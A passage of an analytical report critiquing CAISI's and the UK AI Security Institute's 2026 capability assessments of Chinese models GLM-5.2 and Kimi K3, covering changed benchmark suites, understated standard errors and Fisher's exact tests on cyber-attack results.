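The GLM-5.2 assessment kept the one-parameter fit but changed the benchmarks. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, which removed the abstract reasoning domain, and added ExploitBench. It did not explain the change or say how it weighted the remaining four domains. The fit covered 15 benchmarks, including six older ones, and this time CAISI named them all.

The report is clearer than its predecessor in other ways. It defines a frontier model as one that rates higher than every earlier model from the same country. It also puts a 95% band around each trend line, and any straight line that leaves the band is incompatible with the data at that level. But the band describes the trend, and the report still gives no margin for judging whether GLM-5.2 is "similar" to a particular American model.

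CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI had earlier judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which came out four months before GPT-5.2. Yet the two Chinese models' scores differ by about two points or less on seven of the eight benchmarks they share, with each model ahead on some. The exception is CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 leads by 39% to 32%, but V4 Pro's score there is imputed. Some of the apparent four-month advance may therefore come from the new benchmark suite.

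An evaluator who changes suites can separate the effect of the new suite from that of the new model by also rating the old model on the new suite. CAISI could not do this fully because it had no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro. DeepSeek also later improved quickly in the domain that CAISI dropped. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, close to the 79% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 in the spring. The comparison is approximate because the two organisations average scores differently.

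Later in July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model at the time, only on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall cyber rating on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while other models' ratings draw on more benchmarks. The two institutes warn that this makes the interval wider. But the wider interval accounts only for the smaller number of tasks. A model that is unusually good or bad at writing exploits would get a misleading rating however many such tasks it attempted.

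Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. The difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores is nearly three times the standard error CAISI had published, which is further evidence that the published standard errors are too small. The new report does not explain the difference.

The joint report also says that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models, without naming a statistical test. The exploit results clearly support this claim, since Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The other evaluation, a simulated attack on a company network, gives weaker evidence if the evaluator counts only complete successes. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models in six and seven of ten. Fisher's exact test, which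 is similar to the coin-toss test but compares two separate groups, gives p-values of 0.057 and 0.020 for those comparisons. The gap is clearer in the average number of steps completed, which was 17 of 32 for Kimi K3 against 28.5.

In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its rating method "in the near future". The GLM-5.2 assessment has a one-page description much like the first, and the Kimi K3 report refers readers to "prior published reports". In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre, by then renamed, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.
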